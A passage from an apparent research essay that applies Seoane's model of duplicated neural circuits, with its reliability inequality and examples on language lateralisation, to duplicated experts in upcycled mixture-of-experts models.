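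One could test this explanation by evolving the robots' initial modules as before and then training the duplicated networks with gradients. If duplicated modules no longer specialized more strongly than random ones, the original result would be due in large part to mutation and selection.

### When a second circuit pays for itself

In *Fate of Duplicated Neural Structures*, Seoane (2020) asks when a brain should keep two copies of a circuit. He compares the copies with duplicated genes, but his mathematical model covers only their reliability and the resources they require.

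Suppose a circuit fails with probability ε, correct output is worth b, running a circuit costs ĉ(1 − ε), and coordinating two copies costs c. If the circuit's tasks are independent, Seoane's formula implies that a second copy is worthwhile when

b ε(1 − ε) > c + ĉ(1 − ε)

The left side is the value of having the second copy work when the first fails. A perfectly reliable circuit never justifies a spare.

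Duplication becomes more worthwhile when several subcircuits must all work. If each of ten subcircuits fails 10% of the time, all ten work about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). With two copies of each, at least one copy of every subcircuit works about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). Seoane finds a broad range of costs for which one circuit is best when its tasks are independent, but two are best when a complex ability depends on all of them.

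Identical experts gain nothing in this way, because their failures are not independent. They make the same mistake on the same token, so the left side of the inequality is zero, while the copies still use extra memory. By this calculation, a network should not keep exact copies. Engineers keep them because they expect training to make the copies different, a benefit the model does not include.

Seoane speculates about later changes in a thought experiment about a duplicated neuron. One copy might disappear, or the two might make the computation more robust, divide the task or acquire new functions. One might also process inputs while the other produces outputs, or one might control the other. Experts in the same MoE layer can't form these last two arrangements, because neither receives the other's output for a token before producing its own. Experts in different blocks could.

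Seoane also suggests that duplicates may interfere with each other. In most adults, the main language circuits are on one side of the brain, and people with more symmetrical language circuits more often have language disorders. He suggests that two circuits that could each produce language might conflict, which would make the duplication harmful to the whole brain.

If this is right, the two language circuits interfere because they are poorly coordinated, not because selection favours a part at the expense of the whole. Neither circuit makes more copies of itself by interfering with the other. Some stretches of DNA do spread by inserting extra copies of themselves into a genome, even when this harms the organism. An expert in an ordinary upcycled model can't spread this way, because nothing it does changes the number of its copies. Two experts' outputs can still partly cancel, but the gradient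 of the loss on those tokens then pushes both experts towards a better combined output.
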